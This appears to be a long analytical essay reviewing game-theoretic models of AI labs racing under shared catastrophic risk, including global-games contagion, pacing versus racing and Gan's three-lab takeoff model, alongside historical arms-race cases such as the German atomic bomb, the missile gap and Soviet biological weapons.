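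Suppose each developer cuts corners if its estimate of *t* is above some cutoff. A developer whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether its rival's is higher or lower, so it puts the chance that its rival cuts corners at 50%. It must be indifferent between cutting corners and being careful, or the cutoff would be somewhere else. That means the threshold, (2 − *t*)/5, must equal 50%, which puts the cutoff at *t* = −0.5. Developers with higher estimates cut corners, and those with lower ones are careful.

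In the running table *t* is 0, so both developers cut corners, even when their errors about the payoffs are tiny. Cutting corners is the risk-dominant choice, meaning it has the higher expected payoff if the rival is equally likely to cut corners or take care. Carlsson and van Damme prove that in games with two players and two choices, players make the risk-dominant choice as the errors approach zero. A reform that raises the threshold from 40% to just over 50% would therefore be enough to switch the outcome from cutting corners to taking care.

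Care is harder to sustain with more rivals. Suppose a developer has five rivals, any one of whom can spoil the benefits of care. If that developer is at the cutoff, it has only a one-in-six chance of being the most inclined of the six to cut corners, which is also the chance that all the others will be careful. The value of a shortcut would have to fall by about 2.2 points before care became the better choice, compared with 0.5 points when there is one rival.

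*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) models two countries that each have only a noisy reading of how much military technology favours the attacker, so they may not know whether they are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Even when both are certain that it is a stag hunt, and certain that the other is certain, they can still refuse to cooperate.

Suppose that neither developer's estimate of *t* is off by more than 0.1, and that one of them estimates it at 0. That developer knows *t* is at most 0.1, far below the 2 at which taking shortcuts would always be the better choice. But its rival's estimate could be as high as 0.2, in which case the rival would think *t* could be 0.3. The rival would also think the developer's estimate could be 0.4, and that the developer might therefore believe *t* could be 0.5. Each step of reasoning about what the other believes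 adds 0.2 to the highest *t* they must consider, which passes 2 after ten steps.

Acharya and Ramsay also find that talk often fails in this setting. If only one country can speak, no finite set of messages helps. If both can speak but have only two messages each, talk still fails when the loss from being the only one to defect is small enough relative to the other payoffs.

That cost is the difference between the payoff from mutual care and the payoff from a lone shortcut, which is 2 points in the running table. The proof covers only costs below about 0.4 in that table, so it doesn't settle whether two-way talk could help. The authors say they have no general result.

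The contrast with Baliga and Sjöström comes from what the players are unsure about. Private tastes give countries different reasons to speak honestly, but doubt about shared conditions doesn't create those differences. Public evidence may work better when the doubt is about shared conditions. Baliga and Sjöström mention research on global games in which a sufficiently precise public signal restores both equilibria, so care is at least possible again.

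### How far the assumptions hold

Few executives have ever reasoned through ten layers of "she thinks that I think". In the contagion example, all developers cut corners if they follow the reasoning to the end, but only 17% do if they stop after three rounds. Morris and Shin (2000) reply in *Global Games* that nobody has to do this reasoning. A player who treats every possible share of rivals cutting corners as equally likely, and picks the best response, makes the same choice as one who reasons through every layer. That rule is believable for a manager who has no idea what competitors will do, but less so for one who has dealt with them for years.

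Acharya and Ramsay prefer to treat the endless layers as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions. This is reasonable, but it gives no way to measure how strong the suspicions are. Contagion can also happen without deep thought. If companies simply respond each year to the share of rivals that cut corners the year before, that share goes through the same sequence from 5% to 100%, but slowly and visibly.

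The assumption that tastes are unrelated is also doubtful for AI companies, which hire from the same pool and often answer to similar investors. Suppose two developers have almost the same *x*, and each knows this. The cutoff is then −0.5, as in a global game. When *x* ranges from −2 to 2.2, care becomes possible about 36% of the time, whereas it was impossible with unrelated tastes. But when *x* ranges from −5.8 to 2.2, both developers cut corners about 34% of the time, compared with only 7% for each when tastes were unrelated, because a developer that is tempted now has reason to think its rival is tempted too.

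The contagion depends most on the developers choosing simultaneously. It disappears if one developer chooses first, in full view of the other, and tastes lie between −2 and 2.2. If the first developer is careful, its rival will cut corners only if that rival is one of the 5% who always do, so being careful has an expected payoff of 7.6. If the first developer cuts corners, its rival will too, and the first developer will get at most 5.2. Every developer that moves first is therefore careful, including those that would always have cut corners in the simultaneous game.

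Acemoglu and Wolitzky find a similar benefit in their model, but it depends on the second player seeing the first player's choice correctly. With the payoffs from the running example, if the rival always sees that choice correctly, a developer that moves first does better by being careful unless it thinks the rival is more than 62.5% likely to be the kind that always cuts corners. The threshold is 40% when they choose at the same time. The advantage of moving first shrinks as mistakes become more common, and disappears once the rival would misread careful work as a shortcut 37.5% of the time.

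Repeated interaction helps if a developer can tell when its rival has misread it, because the developer can then try again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that in this case two well-meaning players eventually learn to trust each other. If the developer can't tell, it may see the rival's defensive response as unprovoked aggression and respond by cutting corners too, and a single mistake can leave both doing so permanently.

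## Models of races that endanger every competitor

The payoffs in the running example are invented, so they can't show which game a real race resembles. Several researchers have tried to derive the payoffs from more basic assumptions about how much time a shortcut saves, how dangerous it is and what the winner gets. Most of their recent models include a *shared hazard*, a danger that any developer can create and that falls on all of them. A shared hazard gives everyone a reason to slow down, but it can also make restraint look pointless, since a careful developer may lose everything through a rival's mistake.

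### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race between two developers over multiple rounds. In each round, a developer works either safely or unsafely. Safe work has a cost, *c*, while unsafe work costs nothing and is *s* times as fast. The developers split a benefit *b* each round, and the faster one gets more. The first to finish wins a prize, which they share if they tie. A developer that always works unsafely has a probability *h* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned.

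If the race is short, the prize matters far more than the earnings along the way. Han and colleagues compare average payoffs per round, so winning the same prize in fewer rounds counts for more. If half the prize, won at the safe speed, is worth 1 point, the payoffs are approximately these:

| Own choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Unsafe | 2*s*(1 − *h*) | *s*(1 − *h*) |

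An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize instead of half, wins it *s* times as fast, and keeps it with probability 1 − *h*. In the main example, *s* is 1.5, and the risk of a setback then determines the kind of game.

| Risk of a setback (*h*) | Game |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | Deadlock: both developers prefer mutual shortcuts |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | Assurance game in which shortcuts are risk-dominant |
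| Above 78% | Assurance game in which care is risk-dominant |

Han and colleagues draw only the boundaries at 33% and 78%, or in general at 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*). They call the range between them the dilemma zone, where developers would do better if everyone worked safely but end up working unsafely. They conclude that a short race needs regulation only in this zone.

The same payoffs produce the boundary at 67%, which determines whether trust between rivals can prevent corner-cutting. When the risk is 60%, cutting corners alone is worth 1.2 and mutual care is worth 1, so a developer would cut corners even if it were certain that its rival was careful. When the risk is 70%, cutting corners alone is worth only 0.9, so a developer that trusted its rival enough would be careful. It would need a great deal of trust, because it would still cut corners if it thought the chance of its rival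 doing so was above 18%.

Han and colleagues use evolutionary game theory to model 100 developers who meet in pairs, tend to copy whoever is doing better, and occasionally try something else. These developers have no expectations about each other, so expectations don't affect the outcome. In the long run, such a population spends most of its time on the risk-dominant choice. But a real race for a huge prize may happen only once. In that case, above 67%, what developers expected of each other at the start could lead to either outcome.

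Adding developers widens the dilemma zone. With five developers, its upper edge rises from 78% to 94%, because it is more likely that at least one is reckless and wins. The lower edge stays at 33%.

Sharing the setback changes very little in a short race. When Han and colleagues let a reckless developer's disaster destroy its careful rival's earnings too, the boundaries stay where they were, because a careful developer that has lost the prize has almost no earnings left to destroy.

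The model also includes a conditional developer, which works safely in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Against a rival that is always unsafe, this strategy doesn't help in a short race, because the conditional developer falls behind in the first round, never catches up, and loses the whole prize.

In a long race, the earnings along the way matter more than the prize, and the first round contributes only a tiny part of them. With a benefit of 4 per round, a safety cost of 1 and no chance that unsafe developers are caught, two safe developers earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe ones earn 2 each, before allowing for setbacks. Two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones if the risk of a setback is above 50%. Developers that are always safe can compete with unsafe ones only if the risk is above 64%, because their rivals keep taking business from them.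 For conditionally safe developers, Han and colleagues put this threshold at 25%.

That last figure makes reciprocity look more effective than it is. Han and colleagues assume that a developer's risk rises with the share of rounds in which it works unsafely, but they leave this risk out of the payoff for a conditional developer that is retaliating. Including it raises the figure from 25% to 50%, which is also the point at which mutual care becomes better for both developers. Reciprocity can therefore still sustain care in a long race wherever both developers would benefit from it. Beliefs hardly matter, because a developer that trusts the wrong rival loses only one round's business. However, each developer must be able to see what its rival did in the last round.

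A developer caught acting unsafely loses that round's benefit but can still win the prize. Monitoring is therefore effective in long races but nearly useless in short ones, unless the penalty affects the prize itself.

Han and colleagues also argue that regulators should sometimes encourage risk-taking because it can raise "social welfare", by which they mean the developers' average payoff. That measure leaves out effects on customers and bystanders, so I don't think the advice applies to a technology whose failures hurt the public.

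### Racing towards a bad bet

Companies usually decide how much safety work to do, rather than whether to do any. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match or surpass people at a wide range of mental tasks. Putting resources into speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting them into safety delays AGI but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that hurts every firm, whoever caused it.

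Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, more of the pool goes to speed and less to safety. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom. A firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that firms race "because other firms are racing." A firm that drops out still suffers if somebody else causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

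In a hypothetical race to build AGI, five firms have equal chances of winning. AGI is worth 100 to the winner if it goes well, but there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 500. Even the winner should expect to lose 20, since its expected gain is 80 and its expected loss is 100. A firm in the race has a one-in-five chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 80/5 − 100 = −84. If it drops out and the other four carry on, it still faces the same risk of catastrophe and its expected payoff is −100, so it keeps racing.

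In this example, each firm would stop if the others did, because racing alone would bring −20 and stopping would bring 0. All five firms are therefore in a self-fulfilling race. But a firm without rivals could also take its time. If that cut the risk of catastrophe to 5%, going ahead slowly would be worth 70, and the firm would do that instead of stopping.

The actual model is closer to this second case, since its firms choose a balance between speed and safety. The published findings describe how that balance shifts as firms and resources are added, rather than a choice between a careful equilibrium and a reckless one. A firm still has reason to hurry if its rivals do. A self-fulfilling race requires this, but it isn't enough, because the firms may respond to each other too weakly to support two different outcomes.

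The firms tend to speed up and slow down together, so one of them can slow the rest. UChicago Harris reports that if a company convincingly commits to more safety work and a slower pace, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. A publicly funded project that put safety first could have a similar effect on private firms.

Limiting firms' resources is a less reliable way to reduce the risk of doom. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it also lowers the risk, because they spend part of the increase on safety. Above the critical market size, more resources raise the risk. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with only a few leading firms.

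### Racing and pacing around a safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh's model comes closest to the self-fulfilling race. In it, two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to full speed. The *safety threshold* is the level of capability that current safety research and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant rate *g*, slower than a firm at full speed, and neither firm can influence it.

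Disaster is possible only once the more capable firm passes the threshold. It can then strike at any time, permanently ending both firms' profits. The hazard, or rate at which disasters occur, stays the same or rises as that firm moves further past the threshold. Before any disaster, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both earn more if they advance together.

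*Racing* means developing at full speed whatever happens. Under *pacing*, two firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold moves. A firm that has fallen behind goes at full speed to catch up. A leader slightly past the threshold usually pauses until safety or its rival catches up.

Whether these are equilibria depends on the "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make racing from the threshold exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, possibly rising, hazard. Two cutoffs separate the possible outcomes:

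lower cutoff = (1 − *g*)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − *g*)α

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both firms get when they race together instead of pacing together. If the hazard is below this, both prefer to race together, as in deadlock. The upper cutoff is the growth that a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above it, even a leader whose rival always races would rather spend some time at the threshold, where it is safe.

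In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | Which rules are equilibria | Role of expectations |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | None: both firms prefer to race |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Racing and pacing | They select the outcome |
| Above 1 | Pacing only | None: always racing no longer pays |

The middle row shows the self-fulfilling race. At an effective hazard of 0.9, each firm's future is worth 0.40 times its starting profit if both pace from the threshold, and about 0.34 times if both race. Both firms would prefer to pace together, but neither can bring this about alone.

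Fudenberg and Koh show this with a firm that is at the threshold and slightly ahead of its rival. The firm slows down, and the rival catches up. If both follow the pacing rule, they then continue together at a safe speed. If the rival always races, the leader has given up its lead for only a short period of safety. Its future is then worth 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The difference is only about 1.5%, but a firm that expects its rival to keep racing will still not slow down.

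The pacing rule doesn't always lead to restraint either. A leader already far beyond the threshold prefers to keep racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long and be too dangerous in the meantime. If Amodei is right that AI capabilities have already outrun safety, the firms would first have to pause, and a pause would appeal to them less the longer they put it off.

Faster progress in safety and greater patience both make pacing easier to sustain, but neither guarantees it. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance from the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

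Their mathematics also shows why unconditional restraint would fail in the middle region. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.9 beyond the threshold and one firm commits to pacing forever, whatever the other does. The other would get about 0.42 by racing and 0.40 by pacing, so it would race. Under the pacing rule, it keeps pacing because its rival would see it speed up and race in response. As in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the possibility of a response makes the game resemble an assurance game.

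Keeping a new model hidden before release weakens that reply, but how long it stays hidden matters only when the effective hazard is between the lower and upper cutoffs. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is the best response even to a rival that paces unconditionally, and below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however long the model is hidden.

In between, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. With a constant hazard of 0.9, the limit is about 0.6 units of time. One unit is long enough for a firm at full speed to multiply its profit by seven if its rival stands still. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit is below 0.1, because pacing can survive less secrecy when the firms have less to gain from mutual restraint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research could shorten the lag.

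The model's firms care only about profit, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also cared about harm to society. On the other hand, firms cannot do their own safety research or cheat on it, so they can cut corners only by going too fast.

### What makes three labs hurry

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up AI development. Gan models three AI labs during a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable, and keeps that share throughout. Safety research always gets 5%, and customers get the rest.

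Slower development gives safety knowledge more time to build up. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three labs. If no catastrophe occurs, one lab wins a large commercial prize, and every lab keeps some value of its own. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning. For instance, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance, compared with one in three when all three are level.

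When the labs race, they spend 50% of their computing power on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would set every lab's share at 0.06%. The takeoff would then last 69 months, with a 6% chance of catastrophe. That share is close to a complete halt, and the labs finish at all only because their computing power doubles every six months.

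Gan emphasises that these numbers are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and only the 69 months and the 6% are results. Gan also sets the value of a head start at whatever level makes the labs choose 50%, rather than measuring it in a real market. A less drastic rule that delayed the finish by at most a year would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 47%.

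The labs go faster than they would under the common rule for two reasons. First, they are competing for a prize that one of them will win however fast they all go. Second, a lab that slows down alone reduces only the danger from its own project, a third of the total, whereas a common rule reduces the danger from all three.

Gan compares these forces using what he calls a hurdle, the amount by which a month's delay must reduce the hazard before a lab will accept it. Under the common rule, the only drawback of waiting is that profits arrive later, and the hurdle is 0.25% a month. The contest adds 2.5 percentage points for each lab, raising the hurdle to 2.75%. A lab that waits alone removes only a third of the danger, so its hurdle is three times as high, or about 8.25%.

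| Forces at work | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Length (months) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, and each lab counts a third of the danger | 8.25 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Contest only | 2.75 | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
| Each lab counts a third of the danger, no contest | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The share of the risk due to the contest depends on whether the contest is removed before or after each lab counts all of the danger. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the total reduction from both changes. If each lab first counts all of the danger, the chance falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the total reduction. The average of the two shares is 65%. The order matters because the effects multiply. When a lab counts only a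 third of the danger, every reason to hurry, including the prize, has three times the effect.

The answer also depends on how dangerous AI is. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest's share is 69% when Gan removes the contest first and 20% when he removes it second, an average of 44%. If the chance is below about 12%, no reward for a head start can make 50% the labs' equilibrium choice, because impatience and the shared hazard already push them past 50%. I take from this that the two forces reinforce each other, and I would put little weight on any one percentage.

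The number of labs has a large effect here too. With two labs, the takeoff lasts almost 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With four, the labs put everything except the safety share into research, finish in under 15 months and face an 81% chance of catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that more competitors increase the danger, although Gan gives each new lab its own computing power instead of dividing a fixed pool.

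In Gan's model, any lab would gain by speeding up if all the others followed the common rule, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Expectations therefore don't determine the outcome, and a promise to keep to the rule would hold only if somebody enforced it.

One lab's restraint doesn't achieve much either. If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve.

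Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, in which six AI and chip companies promised safety controls and audits but no limit on speed. He concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from going faster. Audits could still reduce the danger by making labs do more safety work, but the effect is limited. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4%.

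Like a common rule, immediate publication of every lab's capability findings slows the labs to the coordinated pace. No lab can then get ahead, and each takes full account of the danger its research adds to. Gan treats this as an ideal case. Real publications come late and omit details. They would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

### Why the models disagree about restraint

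In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when one developer slows down, its rivals do too. In Gan's model, rivals slow down only partly, and with different parameter values they would speed up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, slowing down can either start a lasting truce or merely give away a lead.

| Model | Can rivals respond during the race? | Response to one developer's restraint | Do expectations select the outcome? |
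|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, short race | Yes, but too late to win the prize | Little or none | Possibly, if setbacks are likely enough |
| Han and colleagues, long race | Yes, one round later | Conditional developers match it | Hardly at all |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | They respond to a credible commitment | They slow down | They affect speed, but the findings do not rest on two equilibria |
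| Fudenberg and Koh | Yes, as soon as they can see it | They pace or race, depending on the equilibrium | Yes, at intermediate hazard |
| Gan | No, each lab keeps to one research share | They slow partly, but could speed up | No |

The two models reach different results mainly because they differ in what developers can do once the race has started. In Gan's model, a lab chooses its research share once, so it can't offer to stay slow for as long as the others do, or threaten to speed up if they don't. Developers in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do both, which is why mutual restraint can survive there without anyone to enforce it. Real companies can also change speed, as Anthropic did when it put off a training run in November 2026. But the longer their work stays hidden from rivals, the more their situation resembles the one in Gan's model.

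A second cause is the prize. When one of Gan's labs drops back, the others become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which is a reason to slow down. But the contest between them also becomes closer, and a month's head start now adds more to a lab's chance of winning, which is a reason to speed up. After a small slowdown by one lab, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value that each lab keeps regardless, where *N* is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs, but the prize must be worth more than three times that value with three labs and more than eight times with four. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that value, so with three labs, the others do not respond to a slight slowdown by one.

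The models also differ on whether greater danger makes developers more careful. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it does, since firms can sustain pacing only if the hazard is high enough. Roussel and colleagues find something similar for two countries. If a loss of control would be bad enough, their model has a "Trust" region, where mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches the opposite conclusion, that making a shared catastrophe worse doesn't deter anybody from deploying AGI. In the model, two players decide when to deploy, and the winner takes nearly everything. A catastrophe would ruin both players, whichever one deployed, so the loss appears on both sides of each player's comparison between deploying and waiting, and cancels out. A worse catastrophe only widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", where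 players deploy even though they expect to lose by it.

The models reach different conclusions because they differ on whether a player's restraint makes the world safer. Tan assumes that the opponent is already accelerating and will deploy anyway, so waiting protects nobody. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down reduces the danger at once, because only the most capable firm's position relative to the threshold matters. A follower that slows down alone reduces the danger much less, or not at all. A company's response to a higher estimate of the danger may therefore depend on whether it thinks it is ahead.

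Gan's conclusion about the accord is also less certain if companies can respond to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle region, an agreement without a speed limit could still help sustain pacing if it let each company see what the others were building before its release. But as Gan points out, the accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so they may not get that information.

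## False beliefs about rivals and the effect of better information

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms find it easier to hold back when neither can hide its progress. But openness can also give developers a reason to hurry, because one that sees inside a rival's laboratory may learn that the rival is only weeks behind.

Information about a rival can concern its *conduct* (whether it is doing its safety work or keeping to an agreed ban) or its *capability* (how far it has got and how fast it could go). In an assurance game, taking care is a developer's best choice once its confidence that the rival will also take care passes the belief threshold, so good news about the rival's conduct favours care. Capability matters because it changes the payoffs. A developer gains more from being the only one to cut corners when doing so could decide who wins.

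Governments have made serious mistakes about both. To find out whether a mistake caused a race, we can ask Biggs' question about what they would have done if they had known the truth. It also matters whether the race consisted of building a weapon quickly, skipping safety checks on it, or breaking a promise not to build it.

### The German atomic bomb

American and British scientists, many of them refugees from the Nazis, urged their governments to work on an atomic bomb because they feared Germany would have one first. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) traces how that fear rose and fell.

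American fear of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the American bomb project's Chicago laboratory, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the United States expected to have any. Compton had no intelligence about the German work. He assumed that German scientists knew what he knew and might have started earlier.

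The Germans knew much the same things as the Americans, but they judged the task harder. At about the time the United States moved from research to production, Germany decided that a bomb would take more effort than it could spare, and it continued with modest research on reactors. The Germans also wrongly thought that nobody else was likely to succeed, while the United States overestimated Germany and raced to build a bomb.

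By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded, and told the Americans, that the German atomic bomb project was making no serious progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, replied in January 1944 that he could not accept this as final while some reports about German raw materials remained unexplained, which meant he was asking for proof that a serious German project did not exist. If losing to a rival would be unbearable, the belief threshold is close to zero, and intelligence will almost never be good enough to bring a government's estimate below it.

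American uncertainty about Germany's atomic bomb project shrank during 1944 and early 1945. In February 1944 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress that the country was probably in a race with the enemy. By June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, whose team followed the Allied armies through Europe inspecting laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was not likely to get one soon, and by the spring of 1945 this was beyond doubt.

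The project carried on. In *Rotblat Account*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat describes leaving in December 1944 because his reason for being there had gone. Others who had joined out of fear of Germany told him they wanted to see whether the bomb would work, hoped it would end the war with Japan, or feared damaging their careers. Japan was not a rival in this race either. CERN Courier notes that people at Los Alamos commonly knew Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb.

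Some officials had other purposes in mind well before this. Rotblat remembers Groves saying in March 1944 that the real aim of the bomb project was to subdue the Soviets. Arjun Makhijani points out that planners had suggested a specific Japanese target, the fleet at Truk in the Pacific, but had discussed using the bomb on Germany only vaguely.

The false belief about Germany therefore seems to explain why the American bomb project began and why it sped up in 1942, but not why it finished. Albert Einstein, who had helped to alert President Roosevelt to the danger, said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail. But by 1944 the people in charge had enough other reasons to continue, and learning the truth about Germany made little difference to them.

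The evidence that this fear led anyone to neglect safety is weaker. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) recount that the physicist Edward Teller worried a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was improbable, but some scientists stayed uneasy until after the first test. Emery-Xu and colleagues think uncertainty about Germany was partly why development took priority over caution. That may be true of the early years. But the test took place on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered, so fear of a German bomb cannot explain why anyone accepted the risk of testing.

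### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets could have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961, when the Americans discovered their mistake, the United States had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

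The belief plausibly hurried the first American missiles along, but it can't account for most of what followed. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, and well over nine-tenths of them came after the belief was corrected, so this programme too kept growing despite better information. Some of the plans may have dated from the years of alarm, but the government had time to change them.

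Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Khrushchev had instead hoped the Americans would think themselves hopelessly behind, give up the race and accept Soviet demands. They argue that the bluff failed because the Soviets never demonstrated what they claimed to have. This explanation is a little strained, since the Air Force believed the claim without a demonstration. A country that thinks it is behind also has little reason to give up if it can afford to catch up, as the United States could.

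This was a race to build large numbers of a known weapon. The figures cover only the number of missiles, not whether anyone skipped tests or safety checks, so the case is much better evidence about arming than about cutting corners.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The third case is about a rival's conduct. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons, and the army then destroyed its stocks. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a treaty banning such weapons. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme at the end of 1971. Britain's draft of the treaty had provided for inspections, but the Americans and Soviets removed them, so neither could check what the other was doing.

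*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes interviews with people who had worked in the secret Soviet laboratories. All of them had attended briefings at which the KGB, the Soviet security service, told them that the United States was cheating by still developing biological weapons and that their country had to do the same. Some thought this was crude propaganda. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit had been superficial.

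According to Leitenberg, the FBI and the army had been feeding the Soviets false information about American weapons research since 1965. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to report that the United States was secretly continuing its biological programme. The National Security Council and the CIA learned of the operation only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Soviet leaders approved the expansion of their own programme a few months later.

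Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who wrote a long history of the Soviet programme, suggested that the deception may have fuelled Soviet work (Bangor Daily News, *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, 2012). At the least, Soviet officials appear to have produced more of an anthrax weapon because they thought the Americans were doing the same. Two years later, Leitenberg concluded from interviews with former officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the treaty.

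Both claims can be true, since a false report could raise the output of one weapon without being the reason for the whole programme. Leitenberg adds that Soviet intelligence never found the supposed American laboratories, and that the leadership's papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the deception. But the decision dates from around 1971 and its records are still secret, so his conclusion depends largely on what people remembered decades later.

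Zilinskas gives several reasons for the expansion that had little to do with American cheating. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov wanted money for genetics, a field that Soviet politics had crippled, and he reportedly said that leaders who would not pay for ten drugs would pay for one weapon. He and a senior general, Yefim Smirnov, argued that the United States was likely to turn genetic engineering into weapons. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped secure funding. Zilinskas thinks the most senior intelligence officials must have known that the American programme had ended, but they may not have told their subordinates.

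The military case for secret weapons was attractive even if the Americans were complying with the treaty. A weapon that no enemy expected would give the Soviet Union a large advantage after a nuclear war, and many of the scientists thought China was the likelier target. Secret weapons are most useful against a rival that has given up its own and sees no need for defences. Cutting corners alone was therefore probably worth more to the Soviet Union than mutual restraint (9 rather than 6 in the running example). If so, even perfect proof of American compliance would not have persuaded it to comply.

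Emery-Xu and colleagues report that Soviet biologists, like scientists on the Manhattan Project, said they favoured performance over safety partly because their rivals might catch up. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed people living nearby. The biologists' statements make it plausible that fear of the Americans led to careless work, but they don't show that it caused this accident.

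In all three races, the people who spread the alarming belief had something to gain from it. Compton wanted a faster bomb project, the Air Force would operate any new missiles, and Ovchinnikov wanted laboratories. They may have been sincere, but correcting a belief will not stop people who use it to justify something they already want. This helps to explain why learning the truth changed so little.

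### When the truth adds danger

Even accurate information about a rival can make a race worse. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) showed this with a model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI.

Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows it down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, so when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster.

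Suppose that capabilities are public and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth just under *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the level of enmity. The second team therefore gains nothing by overtaking as long as *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses that level, or 1 if Δ/*e* is above 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the two teams are equally capable, the winner takes no precautions.

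When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are more careful, because a strong team expects to win anyway. The most capable team then always wins, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When all teams' capabilities are public, even two very strong teams will be reckless if their capabilities are close.

Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

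| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

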